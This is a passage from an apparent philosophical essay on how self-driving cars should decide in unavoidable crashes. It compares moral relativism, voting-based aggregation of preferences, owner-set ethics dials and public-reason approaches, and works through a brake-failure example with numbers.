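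Finally, a belief could be a first reaction or a view that someone reaches after reflection. A person who hears that the pedestrians ignored the signal might set *w* at 0.5, then remember having crossed on red many times and raise it to 0.9. If the car should follow considered beliefs, somebody has to decide how much reflection is enough and what information people should have.

Each of these choices can change what the car does. We cannot use an opinion poll to make them, because we need to make them before we know whom to ask and how to interpret the answers.

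### The practical case

The main practical advantage Pölzler claims is that people may be more willing to buy self-driving cars, and to support laws that allow them, if the cars act on moral beliefs they share. He expects the cars to prevent tens of thousands of deaths a year, since human error causes most accidents, so delaying them would lead to more deaths. Faster acceptance is plausible but uncertain, because most people in a society could agree with the rule the cars follow and still not buy cars that might sacrifice their passengers.

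A relativistic car would also behave consistently with the cars around it. Pölzler imagines a pile-up in which some cars steer away from a boy on one side of the road and others steer away from an adult on the other side. Both might die, although one could have survived if all the cars had followed the same rule. Universalist and relativistic cars both avoid this problem, because every car in a society runs on the same settings. A commentary in Project Syndicate describes a Chinese-made car and an American-made car that are about to collide and whose drivers have different ethical preferences. On an American road, the relativist would apply American beliefs to both cars. If each owner chose the settings, the two cars might follow different rules.

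Pölzler thinks that relativism would reduce moral uncertainty too. A universalist manufacturer has to choose between competing moral theories, while a relativist one only has to find out what people believe. But this advantage depends on relativism being true. Even with an accurate survey, a manufacturer that doubts whether a majority's belief makes an action right will still be unsure whether the action is right.

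The last advantage is that following local beliefs would avoid what critics call moral colonialism, in which a few countries impose their moral views on everyone else. Pölzler expected most self-driving cars to come from countries such as the United States, Germany and Japan. If those cars followed one set of rules everywhere, engineers in a few countries would decide whom cars protect around the world. Azim Shariff, one of the psychologists behind the Moral Machine, told Lester that he leans towards adjusting each model to the country where it will operate.

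The charge of colonialism is hard for a thoroughgoing relativist to defend. If imposing moral views on other societies is wrong everywhere, at least one moral truth is universal. If it is wrong only by the standards of some societies, then a manufacturing country whose people approve of imposing their views does nothing wrong by its own standards. Pölzler avoids this difficulty by treating colonialism as a practical problem. People who feel that foreigners have imposed a rule on them may become hostile to the manufacturer or keep the cars out, which would delay the safety benefits. Universalists can accept this point, as can people with no view about the nature of moral truth.

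### Discriminatory majorities

Suppose most people in a society believe that cars should always save white people before people of colour, or men before women. According to simple relativism, a car in that society morally ought to do so. Many people think this is enough reason to reject relativism.

Some relativists reply that a society can misunderstand its own morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relativist could say that slavery violated the fundamental standards of American society even while many Americans accepted it. This reply would help where a society fails to apply its own egalitarian principles, but not where its fundamental standards are themselves racist. It also makes surveys less useful, because someone would have to work out what the society's standards imply.

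The philosopher David Wong offers a stronger reply by limiting which moralities can be true. He thinks morality serves to promote cooperation and help individuals flourish, and that human nature restricts how it can do this. According to a review of his book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people have physical and social needs, and they are too self-interested for a society to rely on altruism alone. Any adequate morality must therefore include a norm of reciprocity, which requires people to return good for good. Within these limits, several moralities can be true. They often share values but rank them differently.

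On this view, weights of 0.7 and 0.9 for people who cross illegally could both be acceptable. A weight of zero probably would not be, because it would let a car run over any number of jaywalkers to spare its passenger a bruise. Pölzler finds this kind of limited relativism the most plausible, and suggests that it could rule out cars that always favour men or white people. That depends on how we interpret the limits. Societies with rigid hierarchies have often cooperated quite effectively, so the case against such cars would have to rest mainly on the requirement to let individuals flourish, and that requirement would have to apply to every individual.

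Limited relativism is close to the universalist position that we can rule out some options without knowing which is best. Both views rule out racist programming, and both may leave open whether the car with failed brakes should stay or swerve. But a limited relativist thinks that local beliefs make one of the remaining options right, whereas a universalist may think that one of them is better everywhere or that both are permissible.

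Pölzler adds that the danger may be small in practice, since few societies may want strongly racist or sexist cars and human rights law would restrain some of those that do. He notes that Moral Machine respondents in every group of countries tended to favour women over men. This is not very reassuring, because favouring women is also a preference based on gender. If most Germans shared it, a car that followed their beliefs would violate the German ban on weighing lives by personal features.

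### Misuse by the powerful

Udo Di Fabio, who chaired the German commission, fears that autocratic governments would tamper with the software. He told Lester that China might want cars to favour people who rank higher in its social-credit system, which scores citizens on their civic behaviour. Pölzler adds that rich people might bribe officials or manufacturers to protect themselves and their families.

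A government that did this against the wishes of most citizens would be violating the relativist rule. Relativists can also point out that someone could tamper with a universal algorithm. Pölzler nevertheless thinks relativism increases the risk. The settings would have to change as beliefs changed, so a corrupt alteration could pass as an ordinary update. Governments and companies could also influence the surveys by choosing the wording or the participants, or by inventing the results. A national survey is harder to check than a philosophical argument for a universal rule, because anyone can read the argument but few people could repeat the survey.

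### Minorities and dissenters

People within a culture also disagree. In a city where 70% of people mainly drive and 30% mainly walk, the drivers might give people who cross illegally a weight of 0.5, partly because they seldom have to cross a busy road. The relativistic car would then stay in its lane, and the people who walk would bear a risk that they had voted against. To them, a rule set by the local majority may be as much of an imposition as one set by a foreign manufacturer.

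Simple relativism also implies that a reformer who disagrees with the majority is wrong by definition until enough people change their minds, because it holds that the majority's belief makes an action right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists this difficulty among the standard objections, since relativism seems to leave a society unable to criticise itself. Reformers can still criticise a rule by appealing to their society's deeper standards, but they cannot criticise those standards in the same way.

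Relativists could reduce the number of dissenters by dividing society into smaller groups. But people belong to several groups at once, and a religious community may disagree with its members' nation. Groups also share roads, so even if the drivers and the walkers in the imaginary city each had their own moral truth, the car would still need a single rule for a collision between them. If relativists kept dividing society, every individual would eventually have their own truth, and relativism would no longer offer the common standard that made the cars consistent.

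### Local variation without relativism

A universalist can support local settings too. Someone might believe that swerving is right everywhere and still think it wrong to force that rule on a society that prefers staying in lane. Pölzler accepts that universalists can be tolerant in this way, but says universalism does not require it. He also cites psychological studies in which people who regarded moral truths as universal tended to be less tolerant of those who disagreed.

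Relativism does not require tolerance. If a society believes that it should impose its values on others, then on the relativist view that belief is true for its members. Wong thinks that any adequate morality includes peaceful accommodation of people with different views, but he bases this on the universal limits in his theory, not its relativist part. The psychological studies describe how people tend to behave, which is a poor guide to what a regulator should do, because a law can protect local choices whatever its drafters believe about moral truth.

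In the brake-failure example, the tolerant universalist and the relativist could approve the same settings, one for society A and another for society B. But the universalist could say that one society was mistaken, try to persuade it, and refuse to tolerate the mistake if it became serious enough. A relativist would have to say that each society's car was doing the right thing. A manufacturer can therefore adapt its cars to local beliefs without first deciding whether relativism is true.

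## The view that voters or owners should choose

People who reject relativism may still think that everyone should have a say in rules that could get them killed. The public could vote on how cars should behave in a crash, or each owner could choose the ethical rules their own car follows.

### Letting models of voters vote

The public cannot vote on every crash dilemma in advance, because cars may face endless combinations of people, speeds and road layouts. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes building a statistical model of each person's preferences from their answers to a few dilemmas, then combining the models' predicted votes to decide new dilemmas. The method was meant to work without agreement on the right ethical principles, which ethicists have debated for centuries.

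In the first of the system's four steps, voters compare pairs of outcomes and choose the one they prefer in each pair. Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine survey, in which 1,303,778 people had made 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 each.

Second, software estimates what matters to each voter. It describes every outcome with 23 numbers, which cover how many characters of each type are involved (such as women, male athletes or dogs), how many there are altogether, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The outcome's score for a particular voter is

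score = *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>23</sub>*x*<sub>23</sub>

where the *x*s describe the outcome and the *β*s are the voter's weights. The model assumes that voters are somewhat unpredictable. If two outcomes have the same score, the voter is equally likely to choose either. If one scores a point higher, the voter chooses it about 84% of the time, and a lead of two points raises this to about 98%. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

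Third, the system averages all the voters' weights into a single set for the whole society. It does this in advance, because a car about to crash has no time to apply more than a million models. Fourth, the car uses the average weights to score the outcomes it can still bring about, and chooses the highest-scoring one. It would do this only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the choice.

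The researchers could not ask 1.3 million people to vote on new dilemmas, so they tested the averaging step against simulated elections. They repeatedly picked a voter at random and used that voter's model to generate a ballot, then counted the ballots. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average model's choice matched the winner of the simulated election 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

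### What the guarantees cover

Different voting rules can elect different winners from the same ballots. One rule counts only first choices, for example, while the Borda count awards points for every place in a voter's ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule makes little difference when the preferences come from the average model. The option with the highest score in that model then wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option because someone ranked it higher.

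The proof relies on a property called swap dominance. If swerving has a higher score than braking, then under the average model, any ranking that puts swerving above braking is at least as common as the same ranking with the two exchanged. Because this holds for every such pair of rankings, no reasonable voting rule can elect braking while rejecting swerving.

The researchers also proved that the system is stable if it uses either the Borda count or the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each option beats head to head. In a stable system, a car that prefers swerving left to four other options will still prefer it when a truck blocks one of those four. Without stability, blocking an option the car had already rejected could change its choice among the rest for no good reason.

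*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends these results to other definitions of the better option, including the option that a majority prefers. But the guarantees apply to preferences that a suitable model generates, and in the system for cars that model is an average. They do not show that the average represents the voters fairly.

### When the average and the majority disagree

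In the brake-failure example, suppose 45% of people give the full weight of 1 to pedestrians who cross illegally, and the other 55% give them 0.7. The average weight is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.835.

| | 45% of people | 55% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each pedestrian | 1 | 0.7 | 0.835 |
| Weighted cost of staying | 1 | 0.7 | 0.835 |
| Weighted cost of swerving | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
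| Preferred action | swerve | stay | swerve |

A car that follows a referendum stays, because 55% of people would vote for that. A car that uses the average weight swerves, because the average also takes into account how strongly people feel. People in the minority think staying is worse by 0.2, while people in the majority think swerving is worse by only 0.1. Both methods are respectable, so whoever chooses between them decides what the car does.

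This is consistent with the proof that all reasonable voting rules agree, because averaging replaces the groups of 45% and 55% with one set of weights and some random variation around it. The disagreement therefore disappears before the vote takes place.

The simulated elections might not reveal the problem either, because a modelled voter who slightly prefers staying will often vote to swerve. If the costs in the table were scores in the model, people in the majority would vote to swerve 46% of the time and people in the minority 58% of the time. Swerving would win the simulated election with 51% of the vote, but would get only 45% in a referendum.

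Averaging also gives some people more influence than others. The model assigns large weights to voters whose answers follow a clear pattern and small weights to voters whose answers look erratic, so consistent voters move the average further. Their consistency may not reflect careful thought, since someone who always saves women over men is also consistent.

People can also gain influence by exaggerating. If everyone in the 55% group claimed a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the average would fall to 0.78 and the car would stay in its lane, as they wanted. Exaggerating has no effect in a straight vote between two options. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* stresses that voters should not be able to benefit from lying about their preferences or voting several times, and both are easy to do in an online survey.

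### How well the models represent people

Fourteen answers per person provide little data for modeling voters' preferences. In simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues with 20 voters and five options, models based on 30 comparisons per person produced the correct group decision 84.3% of the time, which rose to 92.4% with 100 comparisons. Some of the researchers later helped a Pittsburgh charity use the same approach to allocate donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. The method may therefore work best with a small group that knows the subject well, but self-driving cars affect everyone who uses a road.

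Collecting more answers would not help if the model left out something that people care about. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, fitted a similar model to about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions. The model gave each character a value and subtracted penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve. It correctly predicted 76.3% of decisions, only slightly fewer than the 77.4% predicted by a more complex neural network.

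However, the model made serious mistakes in particular cases. In one dilemma, the car could spare a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally only by swerving into a cat that was crossing legally. About 78% of respondents saved the woman, but the model predicted 41%, so a car that followed it would have killed her. The model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People seem to pay less attention to who has the right of way when the choice is between a human and an animal.

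The voting-based system could not represent the 50% and 80% probabilities in the brake-failure example. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their survey data leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They also accept that people may object to the use of gender and profession, but they regard such problems as limits of their prototype, not of voting itself.

### Training a car with human feedback

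A more recent proposal uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied it to 200 imaginary crashes in which a car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. People chose the more ethical manoeuvre from each pair they were shown. A reward model learned to predict their choices by scoring each action, and the driving program learned by trial and error to choose actions that scored well. Human feedback had a weight of 0.7 in the program's total reward, and built-in safety rules had 0.3.

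The program chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties in only 42.5% of test cases. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the program directly on the built-in reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that the raters had rewarded the car for sacrificing itself, even when another action would have caused fewer casualties, and that the program had learned this preference.

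If people should choose, a program that departs from harm minimisation has not necessarily failed. But this experiment is weak evidence of what people want. Only two raters, both from a college population, provided the feedback. The program also never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half the scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice would not explain why it avoided the left but not the right, so a fault in the training probably caused at least part of the departure from harm minimisation.

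With more raters, the method would face the same aggregation problem as the voting-based system, though less visibly. The reward model learns from all the comparisons together, so a person who supplied twice as many as anyone else would have more influence.

### The ethical knob

If owners choose the ethics of their own cars, nobody has to combine different people's preferences. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a hypothetical dial with three modes. In altruistic mode, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. When only people outside the car are in danger, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

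Because a real car has to deal with probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. The passenger's life has a weight of *x* and the life of each person outside has a weight of 1 − *x*. For each action, the car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of death and adds the results, then chooses the action with the lower total. In the brake-failure example, the total is 2 × 0.5 × (1 − *x*) = 1 − *x* for staying and 0.8*x* for swerving.

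| Weight of the passenger (*x*) | Cost of staying | Cost of swerving | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 | swerves |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.48 | stays in lane |

The decision changes at about 0.56, where passengers value their own lives 1.25 times as much as a pedestrian's. The car will therefore stay in its lane even if its owner is only slightly selfish.

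The main argument for the knob is autonomy. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Jason Millar, who describes technology as a moral proxy because it can carry out a moral choice on someone's behalf. He thinks the user, not the designer, should make that choice. Passengers also have different reasons for their choices, which a single setting for everyone would not account for. A ninety-year-old travelling alone might select altruistic mode, while a parent with a child in the back seat might choose to prioritise the passengers.

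The knob also has a legal advantage. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which can excuse people who harm others to escape a serious danger that they did not cause. It might protect a driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians to save their own life. A programmer who wrote the same decision into a car might have no such defence, since the programmer was never in danger. With a knob, the passenger at risk makes the choice, so the defence could apply, although the passenger might still have to pay compensation.

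Contissa and colleagues recognise that the law would have to limit selfishness. Suppose that a passenger sets *x* to 0.95, and that the car will certainly kill a pedestrian if it stays on course but has a 10% chance of killing the passenger if it swerves. The expected harm, weighted by *x*, is 0.05 for staying on course and 0.095 for swerving, so the car kills the pedestrian. The researchers doubt that this would be legal. They would hold manufacturers liable for a knob that allowed illegal settings, and expect insurers to charge selfish owners more.

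A legal limit would bring back the collective decision that the knob was meant to avoid. If the law capped *x* at 0.55, for instance, every car in the brake-failure example would swerve, whatever its owner wanted.

The autonomy argument also supports altruistic settings much better than selfish ones. People may be entitled to risk their own lives for others, but it does not follow that they may protect themselves by imposing risks on others, such as pedestrians, who do not choose the setting. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means, because nobody can presume that they consent. A customer can assume that a delivery driver agrees to bring a pizza for wages, but not that the driver agrees to be run over so that the customer's car can avoid a truck.

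### Why free choice could make everyone less safe

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that personal settings would be bad even for the people who choose them. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, presents their example of two cars, one carrying two people and the other carrying one. Each person is equally likely to be in any of the three places. The cars then meet in a situation where the people in one car must die.

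If the law makes both cars minimise harm, only the person travelling alone dies. If both cars protect their own passengers and each is equally likely to succeed, either one or two people die, for an average of 1.5 deaths. Each person's risk therefore rises from one in three to one in two.

We can extend the example to show why people would still choose selfish settings. The table gives the risk of death for one of the three people, whom Pan calls Johanna, if chance determines which car's software decides.

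| | The others minimise harm | The others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises harm | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

If the others minimise harm and Johanna protects herself, she dies only when she is alone and the other car decides, a probability of 1/3 × 1/2, or 17%. If the others protect themselves and she minimises harm, she dies whenever she is alone and half the time when she has company, a probability of 67%.

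The selfish setting lowers Johanna's risk whatever the others do, and the same is true for each of them. But if all three choose it, each faces a 50% risk instead of 33%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Leben used to defend his algorithm. Good intentions do not solve it, because Johanna can gain by secretly changing her setting even if she trusts everyone else. Gogoll and Müller therefore wanted governments to impose a single setting, which Bracanović quotes as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

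The argument holds only if most people would choose selfishly when they can, which seems plausible. Bracanović mentions a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves.

The argument also requires everyone to have the same chance of being in each position, which is much less realistic. Under the mandatory setting, someone who always travels alone would die in every such dilemma, while someone who always travels with a companion would never die. If everyone were selfish, the solo traveller would die in only half of them. The mandatory setting lowers total deaths, but it is not in the solo traveller's interest, so they would need a moral reason to accept it.

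Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting is also wrong, because the state would be using some people merely as a means to save others. He adds that it might make people anxious about travelling, much as patients would fear hospitals if doctors could kill one healthy person to save five. He would prefer cars with no rule for choosing between lives. But a car with failed brakes must still either stay in its lane or swerve, and its programmers can foresee which it will do.

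### Whether a vote can justify a rule

A government that imposed one setting would still have to decide the details. The rule "minimise harm" does not specify whether harm to a person who crosses illegally should have a weight of 1 or 0.7, and a vote is an obvious way to decide. Critics of voting-based ethics object that people's preferences cannot establish what a car ought to do.

The Moral Machine began as a description of people's preferences, and three of its designers then helped to propose that cars should act on them. LaCroix objects that this step treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts. He also cites the concern that opinions about such dilemmas may change considerably over time, which would suggest that they are a poor measure of anything permanent.

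Kim and colleagues likewise doubt that any method of aggregating preferences can avoid the naturalistic fallacy, since even a million preferences are still facts about what people want. They also argue that choosing the outcome with the highest "utility" does not make the system utilitarian. Utilitarians use the word for something good in itself, such as happiness, but utility in the voting-based system measures only what people prefer. If most voters preferred to save executives over homeless people, the system would assign executives a higher utility, even if the executives' deaths would cause no more suffering than the homeless people's. Kim and colleagues note that the system's designers claim only that it makes "credible" decisions, and do not say that a credible decision is an ethical one.

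A supporter of democracy can accept all of this and still defend the vote. The defence needs a moral premise, but it can be that people who disagree about a rule that will bind them all should each have an equal say, rather than that machines ought to reflect whatever people prefer. When a parliament votes for a speed limit of 30, the vote gives citizens who wanted a different limit a reason to obey this one, even though it does not show that 30 is the morally correct speed.

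Noothigattu and colleagues mention another possible defence, from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his colleagues. Combining many people's views might produce better moral decisions than any one person would make, because individual mistakes cancel out. This could work when people err in different directions, such as by giving pedestrians slightly too much or too little weight, but averaging would not remove a prejudice that most people share.

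The democratic defence supports a real election better than it supports the Moral Machine data, because players of an online game were not exercising a right to make law. Real democracies also limit what majorities can do. Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal features, for example, would remove gender and age from the model before anyone voted. Noothigattu and colleagues expect their system to incorporate legal and ethical principles in this way, so voters would decide only what those principles leave open. An elected legislature would decide which preferences to exclude, although it would need reasons that did not come from the vote.

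Bracanović replies that majorities can be wrong. He compares the choice of a mandatory setting to abortion, euthanasia and capital punishment, where a referendum would not settle the moral question. But countries still need laws on those subjects, and people who think a law is wrong can accept that a vote was a fair way to make it. His stronger point is that a vote is an unsatisfactory way to break a tie when the stakes are so high and citizens have different basic values. If the brake-failure example went to a referendum, the 45% who lost would have to walk in front of cars whose settings, they believe, give too little weight to pedestrians' lives. Having had an equal vote would give them some reason to accept the result, but they would have a better reason if the majority could also justify the rule to them.

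## The view that rules must be acceptable to people with different values

Defenders of public justification think a government may impose a rule on everyone only if people with different moral outlooks could accept the reasons for it. People who lose a vote might still prefer another rule, but they could see why a sensible person would choose this one.

Many people come to this view because they are pluralists, but "pluralism" can refer to Isaiah Berlin's idea about values or John Rawls's idea about people. Writers often treat the two as one. For example, *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) cites both philosophers for a single commitment to keeping disagreement visible.

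### Berlin on values that conflict

Berlin opposed what he called monism, the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that we can in principle find it, and that all the true answers fit together. He thought genuine values often conflict, as mercy does with justice, even when nobody has misunderstood either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Berlin, he also held that values can be incommensurable, by which he seems to have meant that no "common currency" measures their relative importance in the abstract, and that no value always has priority over another.

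In the brake-failure example, swerving would lower the expected number of deaths but expose the passenger to a greater risk than either pedestrian faces. A monist thinks one of these considerations is basic, or that both matter only because of something else, such as welfare. On Berlin's view, both can matter in their own right, so something valuable is lost whatever the car does.

Berlin's view poses a problem for anyone who has to choose the weights in a formula like that of Geisslinger and colleagues. He accepted that people must balance conflicting claims and compromise, but he denied that a general procedure could determine how they should do so. He thought the right balance depended almost entirely on the concrete situation, but a programmer has to choose the weights before that situation arises.

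### Rawls on people who disagree

Rawls began by observing that people in free societies, who can think and speak freely, come to hold different religions, philosophies and moral theories. He expected them to go on disagreeing however well they reasoned. He called this reasonable pluralism. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, attributes it to the complexity of most issues and to people's different life experiences, which shape their values.

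Either idea could be true without the other. Suppose half of a country's citizens are utilitarians and the other half are strict Kantians, who believe that human dignity forbids sacrificing one person for the good of others. They disagree in the way Rawls described, but if one group were right that a single principle settles everything, Berlin would be wrong. Berlin could also be right about values in a country where everyone happened to make the same choices between them.

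A government that wants to respect reasonable disagreement therefore can't base its rules on Berlin's theory. Utilitarians and many religious believers reject that theory, and they would have the same complaint as a Kantian who had to live under utilitarian rules.

### Why neither idea implies relativism

In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, an extract from his last essay, Berlin (1998) wrote, "I am not a relativist". He denied that a preference for kindness over concentration camps is like a preference for coffee with milk. He believed that human beings share a core of basic values, and that liberty is a real value for everyone, although few people in history have treated it as a leading ideal.

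A relativist can say that staying in lane is right in society A and swerving is right in society B, and see no conflict between the two judgments. Berlin would say that people in both societies have reason to care about both the pedestrians and the passenger, so the conflict arises within each society.

Some critics, including the political philosopher Leo Strauss, thought Berlin's pluralism was indistinguishable from relativism. In his defence, Berlin suggested that relativists could not understand one another's values. This argument is weak because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who likes white coffee can easily understand a person who likes it black. Berlin's claim that some values hold for everyone distinguishes pluralism from relativism more clearly, although it depends on there being a shared core of values.

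Rawls's idea is compatible with any view about moral truth. A utilitarian can believe that her Kantian neighbour is mistaken but has thought carefully, and that he should not have to live under a rule that only utilitarians have reason to accept. Himmelreich likewise says that people who recognise reasonable disagreement can still think that some moral theories rest on better arguments than others.

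### Who may decide about left turns

Himmelreich applies these ideas to an ordinary manoeuvre, the left turn across oncoming traffic. If one such turn in ten million injures somebody, a single driver can ignore the risk, but a fleet that makes a billion of these turns a year will injure about a hundred people. The fleet could avoid most of the injuries by driving around the block, which would make journeys longer.

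A utilitarian might calculate the best balance between safety and time. Himmelreich objects that even if we knew which moral theory was correct, people should have some freedom to act on their own beliefs, including mistaken ones. Surveys can measure disagreement but offer little guidance on how to resolve it. Cars that copied human drivers would also copy their prejudices, since studies suggest that a driver's willingness to stop at a crossing may vary with the pedestrian's race, age and gender.

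Himmelreich thinks we should also ask who has the authority to decide. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, they might deny that a private company had the right to regulate it. Similarly, a manufacturer with excellent arguments for its policy on left turns may have no right to adopt that policy for an entire city. He wants companies to make decisions about basic goods, such as safety, more democratically, for instance through regulation or public deliberation. In Justice Everywhere's interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he compares crashes to abortion because reasonable people disagree about both and need politics to deal with the disagreement.

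Himmelreich also suggests letting passengers set some driving parameters. This fits his argument when the passengers bear most of the burden, as when someone accepts a longer trip to avoid left turns. A passenger who tells the car to use smaller gaps in traffic also endangers people in oncoming cars, who would need a reason to accept that risk.

### Public reason

Brändle and Schmidt explain in more detail what such a reason would have to be. They argue that a liberal democracy has to regulate self-driving cars because the cars put lives at risk, and that because the regulations affect basic rights, it has to justify them to every reasonable citizen. Rawls called this kind of justification public reason.

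This view starts from an overlapping consensus, the political commitments that people share despite their different moral outlooks. People may share a commitment for different reasons. A Kantian might support a ban on treating people as objects because dignity requires it, and a utilitarian might support the same ban because it makes society happier in the long run.

Brändle and Schmidt would then collect all the shared commitments that are relevant to the problem. Some of them conflict, such as a right to travel and a right not to have others impose serious dangers on us. Citizens can revise any of these commitments to make them fit together, and a rule has a public justification if it belongs to the most plausible system that results.

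Leben also took his argument from Rawls, but he relied on the original position, a thought experiment that many citizens may reject. Brändle and Schmidt would use it only in a society whose citizens turned out to accept it.

Supporters of public reason think it makes rules more stable. If rival groups merely strike a bargain, one of them may break it after gaining power, whereas people who think a rule is just have a reason to keep it. Supporters also appeal to political autonomy. Neufeld (2022) describes citizens as politically autonomous when they authorise their own laws and find the reasons for those laws acceptable.

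A society with many shared commitments might justify quite specific rules. Under one of Brändle and Schmidt's example rules, a car would keep its direction unless turning would significantly reduce the risk to whoever is in the most danger. In the brake-failure example, the car would stay in its lane because swerving would raise the highest risk that anyone faces from 50% to 80%. But a society would need to agree on a lot to reach this rule, perhaps including that killing is worse than letting die, which many consequentialists reject.

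### Collective reflective equilibrium

A government also needs a way to work out which moral judgments should influence its policy. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a procedure based on reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting judgments about cases and general principles until they agree. Normally one person does this with their own beliefs, but Savulescu and colleagues use the public's judgments and compare them with several moral theories. They want policy to take public opinion into account without simply obeying it.

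The procedure begins with survey data. Researchers discard answers that change with the wording of a question or the participant's mood. They check that the participants understood the choice, had time to reflect, and represented the whole population. They also compare what people say with what they do, because the two can differ. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis end it. Nobody can observe real choices in crash dilemmas, but experiments in virtual reality might show how much to correct the survey answers.

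Deliberators then test the remaining judgments against moral theories. Savulescu and colleagues prefer to use theories that moral philosophers take seriously after decades of criticism, rather than those most popular with the public. Deliberators give a judgment more weight if several theories support it, partly because more people can then accept the resulting policy. If all or most of the theories reject a judgment, they set it aside, however popular it is. They do not try to discover which theory is true.

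Where possible, members of the public discuss the issues in citizens' juries or assemblies. A smaller group of policymakers and experts considers those discussions and recommends a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process. Once the cars are in use, ethicists should check whether the cars' actual behaviour makes moral sense.

Savulescu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three preferences from the Moral Machine survey and one from another study. They compare these with a strict Kantian view, utilitarianism and contractualism.

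| Public preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | rejects | accepts | accepts | strong claim to shape policy |
| Save women over men | rejects | rejects | rejects | set aside |
| Save the young over the old | rejects | accepts | may accept if the age gap is large | needs more deliberation |
| Save non-disabled over disabled people | rejects | depends on how disability affects well-being | may accept only for very severe disability | needs more evidence and deliberation |

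The rejection of gender as a factor is convincing, because three very different theories agree on it. The result for numbers is less secure. Savulescu and colleagues assume that contractualists would save the larger group, as Harsanyi's argument implies. If they had used Leben's version of contractualism instead, two of the three theories would reject a rule of always saving more people. The outcome therefore depends on which theories are included and which version of each the deliberators use.

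The procedure can also lead to conflict with existing rules. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) placed people in Germany in a virtual car that would hit someone whichever of two lanes they chose. The participants took the victims' ages into account, which the German Ethics Commission had just prohibited. Bergmann and colleagues think such conflicts challenge the commission's rules if the rules do not reflect an equilibrium between principles and intuitions. But the 189 participants whose data they used were 24 years old on average, and they had four seconds to choose a lane, so their choices were closer to reflexes than to the considered judgments Rawls wanted to start from.

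### Reasons for swerving and reasons for staying

To apply public justification to the brake-failure example, we can ask which reasons someone could accept without giving up their own moral outlook.

| Reason | Favours | Could everyone accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people are likely to die | swerving | yes |
| People in heavy machines create most of the danger | swerving | yes |
| The passenger would face a much higher risk than anyone else | staying | yes |
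| The pedestrians ignored a signal that protects everyone | staying | yes, if their lives still count |
| Only total welfare matters | swerving | no, because Kantians reject it |
| Killing is always worse than letting die | staying | no, because many consequentialists reject it |
| The passenger paid for the car | staying | no, because pedestrians have no reason to let money buy safety |

A utilitarian can still support swerving, but has to argue that fewer people will die, not that welfare is all that matters. A Kantian can support staying in lane by pointing to the burden on the passenger. Public justification rules out some arguments but leaves acceptable reasons on both sides, which people may weigh differently.

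Collective reflective equilibrium gives a similar result. Moral Machine respondents preferred to save more people and to spare pedestrians, both of which favour swerving. They also preferred to spare people who obey the law and to let the car continue on its course, both of which favour staying. Utilitarianism favours swerving if only the expected deaths matter, while contractualists are split between Harsanyi's answer and Leben's. Kantians might object to steering the passenger into danger, but strict egalitarians among them might prefer to toss a coin.

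Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases in which some theories support a common judgment and others reject it. They suggest that public attitudes should count for more then and that deliberators could give extra weight to theories that reflect the public's views. The choice then depends again on public opinion, but only after the procedure has removed preferences that no serious theory supports.

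### A fixed floor with local variation

People who accept this kind of pluralism usually propose a fixed set of minimum rights and allow local variation beyond it. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, describes a general design of this kind for machines that reason about ethics. Its universal layer would learn from moral theories, and from cases in which following a principle led to indefensible results, and would then exclude impermissible arguments. A local layer could add the priorities of a culture or institution if they were compatible with the universal layer.

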